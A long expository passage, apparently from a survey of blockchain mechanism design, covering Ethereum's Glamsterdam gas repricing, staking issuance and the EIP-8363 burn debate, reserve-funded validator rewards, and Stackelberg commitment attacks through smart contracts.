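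Separate fees don't make the resources fully independent. Glamsterdam adds to each block a list of the accounts and stored values that its transactions used, so execution also creates data. In the small example, suppose that each unit of execution creates a quarter of a unit of data and the data fee is 1. Each unit of execution then costs at least 1/4 even if execution's own fee is zero, so its use can't exceed 71 percent of its target.

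The gains also depend on demand growing as much as the model predicts. The simulated execution targets are seven to nine times the use in early 2026, and no past data can show what users would do with that much space. Nor has anyone estimated the cost of changing wallets, transactions and contracts to handle several fees.

### Planning for the cheapest overuse

A designer who only wants to prevent excessive growth can do without a demand curve by following Berger and colleagues, who make even the cheapest pattern of overuse cost a chosen amount. As with blobs, the fee depends on z, the running total of use above the target T:

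p_min e^(z/(AT))

where p_min is the minimum fee and a smaller A makes the fee react faster.

The main example uses parameters similar to those of Robinhood Chain. The target is 10 million gas per second, the minimum fee is 0.02 gwei and A is 86,400. The designer wants average use over 30 days to stay below 11 million. To keep machines from falling behind, a second part of the fee rises within seconds when use exceeds 60 million.

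Suppose a buyer wants to use an average of 11 million gas per second over 30 days. Using that amount every second makes the fee climb from the start, until it reaches 20 times the minimum on the last day. By Berger and colleagues' formula, this costs about 3,630 ETH. The buyer could instead use 10 million per second for the first 29.4 days, which keeps the fee at its minimum, and then 60 million per second for the last 14.4 hours. The fee still reaches 20 times the minimum, but the total is only about 900 ETH because the buyer gets most of the gas at the lowest price. Berger and colleagues prove that no other pattern can be more than about 6 percent cheaper than the best one of this kind.

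Staying at the target all month would already cost 518 ETH, so the overuse adds less than 400 ETH. A designer who wants a stronger deterrent can choose a smaller A. Berger and colleagues consider budgets of 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 ETH, or roughly $10 million to $1 billion. If the target stays at 10 million, the cheapest overuse costs 4,000 ETH when A is about 45,000, and 400,000 ETH when A is about 23,000. The fee only has to react about twice as fast to make overuse a hundred times as expensive, because the cost grows exponentially. The designer can also keep the fee smoother by lowering the target, but this gives up some capacity.

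The method replaces the demand curve with an assumption about how much money people, including ordinary users, will spend in total. In a boom, thousands of users could together pay 4,000 ETH in a month without anyone planning to overload the network, and storage would grow faster than the designer intended. The method also can't predict how much execution a shared fee would crowd out, so it doesn't replace estimates like those of Wu and Leonardos.

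### Contracts written for the old costs

Users can respond to a new price by sending fewer transactions, but most contracts can't change their code once they are on the chain. Some have fixed gas limits written into their code. For example, one common method of paying another contract gives the recipient exactly 2,300 gas to run its code. If a protocol upgrade makes that code need more, the payment fails.

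The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a test in which the foundation's teams reran past transactions under the new costs. These included higher charges for reading and changing existing state, which are part of a companion proposal, EIP-8038. Most transactions were unaffected. Most of those that failed would work if the sender allowed more gas, but a small group failed even with more gas.

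The way EIP-8037 returns gas causes one problem. A contract can measure how much work another contract does by subtracting the gas left afterward from the gas left before. Under the new rules, deleting a value created in the same transaction returns its storage gas, so the amount left can go up, making the measured work negative. Depending on how it was written, the measuring contract then either stops or treats the result as an enormous positive number. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that contracts already deployed with this kind of measurement "cannot be fixed".

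*Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, May 2026) reported that developers had settled the final costs for EIP-8037. Glamsterdam went live on Sepolia, a test network, on October 6. Developers then postponed its launch on a second test network, Hoodi, after security researchers warned that it could affect existing contracts. *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Testnet Over Contract Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that developers were reviewing 13 real examples, and *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk* (Brooks, 2026) reports that at most 15,000 contracts could be affected.

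*Ethereum Split Over Glamsterdam Gas Compatibility Fixes* (Thompson, 2026) describes two rival fixes under discussion in November. One relied on versioned opcodes, the basic instructions that make up contracts, and the other on separate credits. Versioning usually means that old programs keep the old instructions while new programs get new ones. But if old contracts also kept the old storage price, they could go on adding state cheaply for as long as people used them. An existing coin's contract, for instance, typically has to save another value for each new holder. Protecting old contracts completely could therefore defeat much of the purpose of the upgrade.

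Developers adopted neither fix. The Ethereum Foundation announced on December 1 that they would go ahead without changing the protocol. The reviews had found roughly 200 issues, none of them critical, according to *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026). The upgrade is due to activate on the Hoodi test network on December 15, with a gas limit of 200 million. Ethereum's page on *Glamsterdam* had listed the main network upgrade for the last quarter of 2026, but as of early December it had no date.

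### Whether this is time inconsistency

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem of time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), in which a plan that is best beforehand may no longer be best once others have relied on it. For example, a government may promise patents to encourage inventions, but once an invention exists, letting everyone use it would do more good. Inventors who foresee this have less reason to invent.

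The same thing could happen with storage. In an invented example, a contract costs its author 6 coins to write and earns 10, and the data it stores costs everyone else 3. Once the contract exists, the designer could raise the price of storage. The contract would then store less, reducing the cost to others from 3 coins to 1. Its author would lose 1 coin of earnings and pay 4 more in fees, which only move money to other people.

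| What happens | Author's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| The author writes the contract and the price stays low | 4 | 1 |
| The author writes the contract and the designer then raises the price | −1 | 2 |
| The author expects the increase and writes nothing | 0 | 0 |

The designer would like to promise a low price and then raise it. An author who expects the increase doesn't write the contract, so a designer who can't make a binding promise gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

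Glamsterdam only partly fits this. Contract authors relied on the old costs, and many can't undo their choices, but the developers were under no obligation to keep those costs. The Ethereum Foundation notes that the developers last changed the gas costs of state operations in 2021, and Silva and colleagues say that a later proposal could change the 1,530 figure again if a higher gas limit speeds up growth.

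Ethereum's case also differs from the example because the developers got new information when state began growing much faster after the gas limit doubled. A designer in 2021 who could make a binding promise would probably not have promised to keep storage costs fixed forever, because that would have made it harder to raise the gas limit safely. A better promise would have been to raise the costs if state grew too fast. Raising them now is consistent with such a plan, even though it hurts people who expected them to stay the same.

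Existing contracts gave Ethereum's developers a reason to hesitate, whereas the designer in the example raises the price because the contract already exists. The developers delayed the test for about seven weeks to check those contracts. The ordinary difficulties of changing a rule explain this delay better than time inconsistency does. The theory is more useful for understanding contract authors' fears about the next increase, since they have no guarantee that developers will be as careful again.

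Separate fees could make those fears less important. With a single fee, keeping storage growth near 120 GiB a year at a gas limit of 500 million would take about 5,100 gas per byte, so Ethereum's developers would again have to change the gas amounts that contracts depend on. Wu and Leonardos's version with three fees keeps the charge at 1,530 gas per byte and lets the storage fee rise or fall instead. Contract writers could then rely on how much gas an operation uses, even though they couldn't predict its price in ETH.

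## Setting the reward for staking

In proof of stake, the designer has to pay participants as well as charge them. The designer commits to a reward in newly issued coins, and holders respond by choosing how much to stake.

Ethereum issues 64√D gwei every 6.4 minutes, where D is the total stake in gwei. With D in ETH instead, this works out to

Issuance per year: 166.3√D

Yearly yield: 166.3/√D

On August 7, 2026, holders had staked 41.78 million ETH, or 34.3 percent of the supply, according to Sawinyh's article *EIP-8363* (2026). At that level of staking, the yield was 2.57 percent and issuance was about 1.07 million ETH a year. Doubling the stake would lower the yield by 29 percent but raise total issuance by 41 percent. In the proof-of-work contest, miners instead divide a fixed reward.

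### How holders respond to a lower reward

*Towards a Formal Framework of the Ethereum Staking Market* (Arnold, Beccuti and colleagues, 2025) models three groups of ETH holders. Solo stakers run their own machines. Exchange customers stake through a company such as Coinbase. Liquid stakers use a provider such as Lido, which gives them a tradable token that they can invest elsewhere while their ETH stays locked. In the model, holders can't change groups and decide only how much to stake.

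| | Solo | Liquid staking | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | 25,000 | 200,000 | 925,000 |
| Fee on rewards | none | 10% | 25% |
| Outside income | none | 2% | none |
| Fixed cost per year | 0.4 ETH | none | none |
| Other cost of staking d ETH | 0.00053d² | 0.0038d^1.5 | 0.0048d^1.5 |

The costs in the last row include effort and risk. Arnold and colleagues chose these costs and the group sizes to make the model reproduce the actual distribution of stake, rather than measuring them.

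Stakers also share 300,000 ETH a year in MEV, the profit from ordering transactions. The total return per staked ETH is then

r = 166.4/√D + 300,000/D

Each holder is too small to affect r noticeably, and stakes until the income from a little more stake equals its cost:

Solo: r = 0.00106d

Liquid staking: 0.9r + 0.02 = 0.0057√d

Exchange: 0.75r = 0.0072√d

In equilibrium, the amounts all holders choose must add up to D. The solution is a total stake of 33.3 million ETH with a return of 3.78 percent. Issuance provides 2.88 percentage points of that return.

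Arnold and colleagues compare this with a lower schedule from *Reward curve with tempered issuance* (Elowsson, 2024), which divides the yield by 1 + D/33.6 million. If nobody reacted, the issuance yield would halve to 1.45 percent. But as holders withdraw, the yield rises, and those who remain get more MEV per coin. The new equilibrium has 24.8 million ETH staked, an issuance yield of 1.92 percent and a total return of 3.13 percent.

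The next table shows how much each group's stake falls. Each version adds an assumption to the one before.

| Version | Solo | Liquid staking | Exchange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | −18% | −21% | −32% | −25% |
| Solo stakers dislike irregular MEV income | −25% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Owners of 6.5 million ETH on exchanges never react | −27% | −24% | −20% | −22% |
| Lido raises its fee | −27% | −26% | −19% | −23% |

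Arnold and colleagues' conclusion that solo stakers respond most to lower issuance and that exchanges gain market share holds only in the last two versions of their model, which assume that nearly half of the exchange customers' stake stays put. In the basic model, solo stakers respond least and their share of the total rises slightly. Interviews by Zhu, Korinek and Duckworth (2025), in *ETH Issuance Discovery Research*, suggest that solo stakers are the most vulnerable group, but can't show how much more vulnerable they are.

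The last version is a three-stage game, in which Lido sees the reward schedule and sets its fee before holders choose their stakes. Arnold and colleagues use a fee of about 13 percent instead of 10, which restores Lido's previous profit, but they don't solve for Lido's best fee.

The figure for MEV also looks too high for 2026. In *EIP-8363*, pintail, de Tychey and colleagues (2026) estimate that validators earned at most 78,300 ETH from MEV and tips in the year to July. With that number and the same costs, the basic model predicts that stake will fall by 29 percent instead of 25 percent.

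### Why solo stakers lose the most profit

Solo stakers lose a larger share of their profit than any other type of staker in every version of the model for which Arnold and colleagues report it, regardless of how their stake changes. To see why, suppose that three holders each stake 32 ETH and the reward falls from 3 to 2 percent. Their fees, fixed costs and outside income are those in the model, and they have no other costs.

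| Holder | Profit at 3% | Profit at 2% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo staker | 0.56 ETH | 0.24 ETH | −57% |
| Exchange customer | 0.72 ETH | 0.48 ETH | −33% |
| Liquid staker | 1.50 ETH | 1.22 ETH | −19% |

The solo staker's reward falls by a third, but the fixed cost of 0.4 ETH doesn't change. Below a reward of 1.25 percent, this staker loses money. A larger solo staker, with 320 ETH, would lose only 35 percent of its profit from the same cut. The liquid staker would still earn 0.64 ETH a year from outside income if the protocol paid nothing.

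Outside income also hurts solo stakers indirectly. Holders who have it are less likely to stop staking after a cut, so total stake stays higher and the yield recovers less. If everyone else kept staking in the basic model, solo stakers would earn an issuance yield of 1.45 percent, which barely covers the fixed cost on 32 ETH.

The model may understate how many solo stakers would quit. In the basic version, the average solo stake falls from about 36 to 29.5 ETH, but Ethereum requires at least 32 ETH to run a validator, so a real solo staker would have to choose between staking 32 ETH and staking nothing. The model also keeps the number of solo stakers fixed, even in the version where their risk-adjusted profit turns slightly negative.

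### The debate over cutting issuance

pintail and colleagues want the reward to disappear before most ETH is staked. Under the current curve, the yield would still be about 1.5 percent if holders staked the entire supply. The supply would then also grow by 1.5 percent a year, so nobody's share of it would increase, but everyone would bear the costs of staking. Holders might stake anyway, because anyone who stopped would see their share shrink.

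They also argue that too much stake can make Ethereum less secure. The protocol punishes some attacks by destroying the attacker's stake, but if one operator held a large part of all ETH, its customers could organize an upgrade to reverse the punishment. Customers who expected this would worry less about the operator's behaviour, which would help it grow further. Tokens such as Lido's could also replace ETH as the money people use on Ethereum, making users dependent on the companies and organizations behind those tokens.

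Their proposal would destroy a fraction of validators' rewards equal to

(D/60.25 million)^(3/2)

The fraction reaches 100 percent when holders have staked about half of the supply. At the August stake, it would be 57.7 percent, leaving a yield of 1.09 percent. The protocol would soften the change by doubling rewards at first and lowering them to the normal level over 18 months. The designer doesn't have to know anyone's staking costs, because holders would stop adding stake once the yield no longer covered their costs and risks.

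The proposal would also change the incentives of large operators. Under the current curve, an operator of any size earns more by adding stake. With the burn, an operator with a share x of all stake loses issuance income by growing if the burned fraction is above

(1 − x/2)/(1 + x)

At August's total stake, this applies to operators holding more than about 39 percent of it. An operator with a quarter would still gain from growing until the total reached about 47.5 million ETH.

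A burn also avoids a problem with lowering all rewards. *Properties of issuance level* warns that lower issuance can make the rewards and penalties for validators' duties too weak compared with MEV. pintail and colleagues calculate the burn from what a validator would have earned by doing its duties perfectly, so missing a duty costs as much as before. But with less net income, a validator needs about 3.8 times as long to earn back the cost of an outage.

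Stani Kulechov, the founder of the lending platform Aave, raises the most serious objection. He accepts the goal of preventing concentration but argues that a yield near zero would drive out people who stake for income and leave regulated companies that stake for other reasons. Sawinyh reports Kulechov's example of a home validator with 32 ETH, $500 of yearly costs and a 30 percent tax rate. At the August stake and a price of $1,912 per ETH, this validator would keep about $600 a year from issuance under the current curve. With the full burn, and with rewards taxed before the burn, it would lose about $300 a year. Kulechov's business has an interest in the outcome because many people borrow ETH to stake it.

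Others dispute the urgency. In the forum discussion of *EIP-8363*, supporters projected that holders would stake more than 70 million ETH by January 2028 if the queue of new validators stayed full and few validators left. This assumes that new validators would keep joining at the same rate while the yield fell to 2 percent. One critic objected to changing monetary policy to address a problem that nobody had yet observed. Another participant suggested reducing rewards only near the dangerous range, which would not affect current stakers' income. A third, a solo staker, considered the 32 ETH minimum, the hardware and the complexity of the setup bigger obstacles than the yield.

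The proposal appeared on August 4, 2026, two days before the deadline for suggesting changes to Hegotá, the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam. On September 7, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) reported that its protocol teams had unanimously declined to support the proposal for Hegotá. They said this was not a judgement on the proposal's merits and called for a broader process to decide issuance policy. The current curve therefore remains in place. Sawinyh reports that one of the proposal's authors had warned that delay would make a cut harder, because the number of people earning money from the existing rules grows every month.

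### Splitting a stake among validators

Ethereum applies its staking limits to each validator, but one owner can run thousands of validators. An upgrade in May 2025 raised the maximum stake that counts for a single validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH and left the minimum at 32 ETH.

*Effective-Balance Design in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies how such limits affect owners. The designer first commits to a reward rate, a minimum and a maximum. Owners then choose how many validators to run. After seeing one another's choices, they choose how much to stake.

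Splitting a given stake between validators changes neither its reward nor its cost. But two validators require twice the minimum stake, so an owner who runs two is committed to staking at least that much. This commitment can lead a rival to stake less, just as the leading firm's output leads its rival to produce less in von Stackelberg's model.

In Zhang and Wang's example, two owners have the same costs, and each validator needs at least 0.625 units of stake. If an owner stakes q and the total is Q, its payoff is

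(13/6)q/√Q − q − 0.075q²

The next table works out what happens if owner A splits its stake between two validators while owner B runs one.

| Maximum per validator | A's validators | A's stake | B's stake | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| None | 2 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.457 | 0.370 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.524 | 0.363 |

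A is slightly better off with one validator when there is no maximum, but prefers two when the maximum is 0.8. B then keeps one, because it would earn only 0.346 if it also split. The maximum raises total stake from 2.00 to 2.05, even though it limits how much stake counts for each validator. But in both cases A's payoffs from one validator and two differ by less than half a percent, so a small error in A's assumed costs could reverse the prediction.

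Zhang and Wang's designer values total stake and the number of validators. The validator count is a poor measure of decentralization, since the example ends with three validators instead of two but still has only two owners.

In a simulation, lowering the minimum stake from 32 to 30 ETH increases the number of validators by 5.9 percent and total stake by 0.1 percent. This is weak evidence about Ethereum, because the costs were assumed and about 62 percent of the potential stakers were generated artificially. Most of the others were Lido users, whom the simulation treats as willing to run their own validators.

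### Paying rewards from a reserve

Ethereum can always issue more coins, but other protocols, such as Cardano, pay part of their rewards from a limited reserve. That reserve has to last until transaction fees can support enough validators. *Reserve Depletion and Security Runway in Proof-of-Stake Systems* (Penna and Schneider, 2026) calculates how large the reserve must be at any given time.

In their model, N identical validators choose how much secure block space to supply. If the total is s, users pay a fee of F − gs per unit, where F measures demand and g is how fast the fee falls as supply grows. The protocol puts a share θ of the fees into the reserve and pays out a fraction ρ of the reserve each period. With R coins in the reserve at a price of P dollars, a validator that supplies a earns

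(a/s)((1 − θ)(F − gs)s + ρPR) − κa²/2

The last term is its cost in dollars. If validators consider only the current period, the equilibrium supply satisfies

As² − (1 − θ)Fs = BPR

where A = κ/N + (N + 1)(1 − θ)g/N and B = (N − 1)ρ/N. This holds as long as the fee stays above zero. Solving for R gives the smallest reserve that supports a required supply s.

With Penna and Schneider's illustrative numbers and a required supply of 1, the smallest reserve is

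R = (0.84 − 0.75F)/(0.032P)

If F and P are both 1, the protocol needs a reserve of about 2.8 coins. A reserve of 9 coins would be more than enough, but not if the coin's price then fell by 70 percent. If F rose to 1.12, fees alone would be enough. If F fell below 0.8, no reserve would be large enough, because even free block space would not attract enough users.

If price and demand stay constant, the reserve drops below the required level after 37 periods, when it still holds almost a third of its original coins. A designer who waited for the reserve to run out would notice the problem too late.

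This threshold depends on validators optimizing one period at a time and ignoring how their supply affects the fees that go into the reserve and later pay them. With the numbers above and F = 1, total fee income is highest at a supply of 0.625 and falls beyond that, so a validator who adds supply near the required level of 1 reduces what goes into the reserve. A validator who looked ahead and valued a larger reserve would supply less, and the protocol would need more coins than the formula indicates.

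Penna and Schneider's condition for validators who look ahead gives the opposite result at this level. It places the turning point at about 1.04 instead of 0.625. The difference arises because the condition uses the effect of extra supply on the validator's own fee income, whereas the reserve receives a share of everyone's fees. If the protocol put no fees into the reserve, looking ahead would make no difference, since validators could not affect the reserve's future size.

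## When users commit first through smart contracts

On a blockchain like Ethereum, ordinary users can bind themselves to rules by publishing smart contracts, though they can't set the rules for the whole network. A smart contract runs exactly as written, and its author usually can't change it later. Anyone can read its code, and one contract can check which others exist. A user could therefore promise to bid a certain amount only if other users have made matching promises.

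### How a contract turns a follower into a leader

In von Stackelberg's duopoly, firm 1 made 6 units and firm 2 responded by making 3. Any announcement by firm 2 that it would make more was a bluff. Now suppose that, before firm 1 acts, firm 2 can deploy a smart contract that controls its own output. If the contract fixes that output at 6 units, firm 1's best response is to make 3. The firms have swapped roles, and firm 2 earns 18 instead of 9.

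Firm 2 can do better still if its output depends on firm 1's. Suppose the contract commits firm 2 to making 5.95 units if firm 1 makes at most 0.1, and 12 units otherwise, which would drive the price to zero. Firm 1 then makes 0.1 units and earns about 0.6. Firm 2 earns about 35, nearly the 36 that a monopolist would earn.

This is a reverse Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a response rule instead of an action. Let r be the rule, L the leader's payoff and F the follower's. The follower chooses y, knowing that the leader will then do r(y), so it picks the y that maximizes

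F(r(y), y)

The leader chooses the rule r that maximizes L(r(y), y), given how the follower will react. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, point out that the leader in such a game is whoever announces a strategy first, even if that player acts last. Ethereum's base fee formula is also a response rule, since the next price depends on how much gas users buy.

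Ho and colleagues wanted to avoid threats that would also hurt the leader, because followers may not believe them. If firm 1 ignored the threat in the duopoly, firm 2 would earn nothing by making 12 units and would rather make fewer, but a contract would force it to make all 12.

A response rule can also work without a threat of disaster. *Reverse Stackelberg games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives an example in which the leader chooses x to minimize (y − 5)² + x², and the follower chooses y to minimize x² + y² − xy. If the leader can only commit to a number, its best choice is x = 2. The follower responds with y = 1, and the leader's objective is 20. If the leader instead commits to the rule x = 2y − 10, the follower's best choice is y = 5, which makes both x and the leader's objective zero. The follower's objective rises from 3 to 25.

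*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a set of moves that a player rules out for itself. Choosing a contract becomes a new move at the start of the game, and backward induction solves the enlarged game. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that a single contract gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. If two players deploy contracts in turn, the first contract can depend on the second, which gives a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

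Adding contracts can quickly make the game enormous. A player with 20 two-way decisions can rule out either option or neither at each, which allows up to 3.5 billion contracts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for solving games with two contracts when players can see all earlier moves, but with hidden moves the problem is NP-hard even with one contract. Bids for the same block are hidden moves if bidders can't see each other's bids in time to respond. They can still respond to each other's contracts, because those are public.

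### A lottery in place of an auction

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how one bidder could use a contract to replace an auction for block space with a lottery. Suppose a block has two places, and users 1, 2 and 3 value inclusion at 6, 8 and 10 coins. Everyone knows these values, and there is no base fee. In a first-price auction, users 2 and 3 bid just above 6, because user 1 won't pay more than that. User 1 gains nothing, users 2 and 3 gain about 2 and 4 coins, and the block producer earns about 12.

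Now user 3 deploys a contract before anyone bids. If both other users deploy contracts that commit them to the smallest possible bid, user 3's contract bids twice that amount. Otherwise it bids just above 6, as user 3 would have done anyway.

If the others comply, user 3 gets a place for almost nothing. Users 1 and 2 are tied, so each has an even chance of getting the other place. User 1 can expect a gain of 3 instead of 0, and user 2 can expect 4 instead of 2, so both comply. The producer's revenue falls from about 12 to almost nothing.

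The other users have to bind themselves too. If user 2 had only promised to bid the minimum, it could bid slightly more and be sure of a place. User 1 would then raise its own bid, and the price would climb back to 6. The users therefore face a kind of prisoner's dilemma. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment produces cooperation in the standard dilemma, but that commitments conditional on one another can. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to a 1971 book by Howard and to Tennenholtz's 2004 work on players who write programs that respond to one another's programs. Players have to reveal their strategies, which can be difficult in practice, but smart contracts do this automatically.

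In this example, any of the three users could lead. The next table shows what each can expect.

| Leader | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Producer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (auction) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| User 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| User 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 16 |
| User 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

Every user does better than in the auction, whichever user commits first. But the total value falls, because a place can now go to user 1, who values it least.

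If user 1's value is 3 instead of 6, user 3's contract fails because user 2 refuses it. The auction price is then only 3, so user 2 gains 5 by bidding normally and can expect only 4 from the lottery. User 3 could promise user 2 the other place, but user 1 would then gain nothing from the arrangement and would bid up to 3 again.

User 1 can succeed where user 3 fails, by threatening to bid just above 8 unless the others comply. If user 1 did so, user 2 would get nothing, and user 3 would have to bid above 8 and would gain only 2. Users 2 and 3 therefore accept the lottery, which gives them expected gains of 4 and 5, although they would have gained 5 and 7 in an ordinary auction. The total value falls from 18 to 12. Unlike user 3's contract, this one relies on a threat that would be expensive to carry out, because user 1 would pay 8 for a place worth 3.

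### When users comply

Suppose n users compete for m places, with values v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ. In the auction, each winner pays about vₙ₋ₘ, the highest value among the losers. The leader can promise places to some users outright, because those with very high values won't risk a lottery. If k users have guaranteed places, including the leader, the remaining n − k share m − k places. One of them with value v prefers the lottery to winning the auction if

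v(m − k)/(n − k) > v − vₙ₋ₘ

The proof in Landis and Schwartzbach's paper prints this inequality with its sign reversed, which describes the users who refuse. Rearranging the correct version gives

v/vₙ₋ₘ < (n − k)/(n − m)

The user with the highest value is the hardest to persuade. If the leader has a low value, it has only k − 1 promises left for the highest-value users, so the highest value in the lottery is vₙ₋ₖ₊₁. Substituting this for v gives the condition that Landis and Schwartzbach state, which is correct when there is no base fee. With three users, two places and k = 1, the limit is 2. In the example led by user 3, the ratio is 8/6 when user 1's value is 6, and 8/3 when it is 3.

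The leader can treat users who have never heard of the scheme like those with guaranteed places. They bid normally and get in, and the lottery allocates the remaining places.

### How often the condition holds

Landis and Schwartzbach measure congestion by α, where n = (1 + α)m for n users and m places, so an α of 0.5 means three users for every two places. They report that the condition almost always holds in large auctions if α is below 0.53 and values are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range (a uniform distribution). For Pareto distributions, in which most values are close to the minimum and a few are much higher, they report a threshold that depends on the distribution's shape and approaches 0.69.

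The uniform result also assumes that the leader promises 69 percent of the places outright, and it depends on an error in its proof. The exponent in the formula for the ratio of two values is too large, which makes high ratios look rarer than they are.

Evenly spaced values show why the uniform case is so close. If the values are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, and the top k users have guaranteed places, the highest value in the lottery is n − k. The user with that value would gain (n − k) − (n − m) = m − k in the auction. The lottery gives the same user a chance of (m − k)/(n − k) at a place worth n − k, so the expected gain is also m − k. The user is therefore indifferent between the two at any level of congestion.

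Random uniform values vary around this even spacing, so for any given k the condition holds only about half the time. A leader who knows the values has better odds because they can look for a k that works.

For Pareto values, by contrast, the published thresholds are conservative. Suppose values are at least 1 coin and exceed x coins with probability 1/x². There are 200 users and 100 places, so congestion is 1, and the leader promises half of the places outright. The auction price is about 1.41, and the highest value in the lottery is about 2. A user with that value would gain 0.59 in the auction but expects 0.67 from a one-in-three chance in the lottery, so everyone complies.

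Landis and Schwartzbach also compare the users' total gain under the contract with their gain in the auction. For uniform values, the ratio is at least about 1 + α in large auctions. They suggest this arguably favours lotteries when values are similar, but the ratio leaves out the producer. With values between 0 and 1 and congestion of 0.5, the auction's winners value their places at 2/3 on average and pay 1/3. In a lottery, the average winner's value is 1/2. The lottery therefore raises the users' gain by half but lowers the total value of the places by a quarter.

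### What stands in the way on Ethereum

EIP-1559 limits what users can save, because they have to pay the base fee even if they all cooperate. In the example with values 6, 8 and 10, if the base fee is 3 coins, users 2 and 3 need a tip of just over 3 to beat user 1. User 2 still gains 2 in the auction, but the lottery is worth (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5 to them, instead of 4 without a base fee. At a base fee of 4, the auction and the lottery are worth the same to user 2, and above that user 2 refuses the lottery.

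The general condition in the paper misses part of this effect, because it subtracts the base fee from the user's value but not from the price to beat. If B is the base fee, the condition should be

(v − B)/(vₙ₋ₘ − B) < (n − k)/(n − m)

As the base fee approaches the highest losing value, the left-hand side grows without limit unless v is also close to B. In calm periods tips are already tiny, so a contract can save almost nothing. The scheme could work only during a surge in demand, before the base fee has risen to match it.

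Risk aversion also makes users less willing to enter the lottery. User 2 must give up a certain gain of 2 for a 50% chance of gaining 8. A user whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the gain would be indifferent, since √2 is half of √8, and a more risk-averse user would refuse.

The leader also has to know the other users' values. Landis and Schwartzbach argue that users can estimate these fairly well when there are many bidders, as existing services do to recommend tips. A wrong guess costs a high-value leader little, because its contract falls back on a normal bid. But a low-value leader whose threat fails could pay more than its place is worth.

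A contract may also be unable to control what people bid. On Ethereum, the sender of a transaction sets the tip when signing it. A contract could hold a deposit and keep it if the user bids more than promised, but the user might bid again from an account that the contract doesn't cover. The model avoids this problem by giving each user exactly one transaction. It also ignores the cost of deploying and running contracts, which could easily exceed the savings for someone sending a single payment. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest thinking of the three bidders as exchanges that each send many transactions for their customers.

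Everybody would rather lead than follow, and block producers decide whose contract comes first. The contracts must be on the chain before the auction they affect, so the producer of an earlier block could reorder them or leave them out. A user who expects a threat could also deploy a contract first, committing to bid normally whatever happens. Producers can also make commitments. *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, describes an attack in which the producer takes all the MEV from users.

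### Rules that resist commitments

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players commit, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), they test two contracts that hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete.

In one of these contracts, the buyer and seller each pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks a digital fingerprint of the item, and the buyer loses the deposit if the item was the right one. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and each deposit is 3. An honest sale gives the buyer 4.

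The seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer first commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who refuses gets the money back and ends up with 0. A buyer who complies gets the item, worth 10, but loses the price of 6 and the deposit of 3, which leaves 1, so the buyer complies. The seller neither gains nor loses from this, so the attack requires a seller who chooses to hurt the buyer anyway. In this simplified version, a deposit above 4 would prevent the attack. In the full version, the seller can also send meaningless data, and no deposit is large enough to prevent the attack.

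The other contract uses an outside judge who occasionally makes mistakes. A false dispute could cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to force one. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this contract is resilient. The two contracts do the same job, so a designer can't tell from a rule's purpose alone whether it is resilient. Checking for resilience is quick for two players who see each other's moves but NP-hard in general.

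They left open how to design resilient rules, and recent work on auctions has mostly dealt with other kinds of cheating. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (2026) considers cheating by a single user, by block producers, and by producers working with users, but not by a group of users acting without a producer. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) uses contracts and deposits to stop an auctioneer from inventing bids.

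Researchers have made more progress on threats against Ethereum's validators, who vote on which blocks belong to the chain. In *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*, Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024) show how a single block producer could exploit the rewards for timely votes to pressure validators into supporting its version of the chain. They propose a different reward rule to restore validators' role as a check on block producers.

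Nobody appears to have used the lottery contract on a live blockchain. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) is the closest evidence that such schemes are practical. It describes three working contracts that pay Ethereum validators to undermine the protocol, including one that pays them to leave. But a contract can confirm a validator's exit from the public record before paying, whereas proving that a user hasn't bid from another account is much harder.

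### Committing against the designer

Users can also use a contract to target whoever sets the fees. In *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, Hajjar (2024) studies an exchange that runs as a smart contract. Liquidity providers earn a fee on each trade for supplying the coins. The exchange's governing group can take part of this income as a protocol fee.

The providers could copy the exchange's code and run a version without the protocol fee. But some traders use only the larger exchange, to avoid paying for two transactions. If 20 percent of traders do this, Hajjar's formulas imply that the governing group can take up to 20 percent of the trading fees before a copy can win a lasting share of the market. If the group took 30 percent, the original exchange would keep two thirds of the trade, and above 40 percent it would eventually lose all of it.

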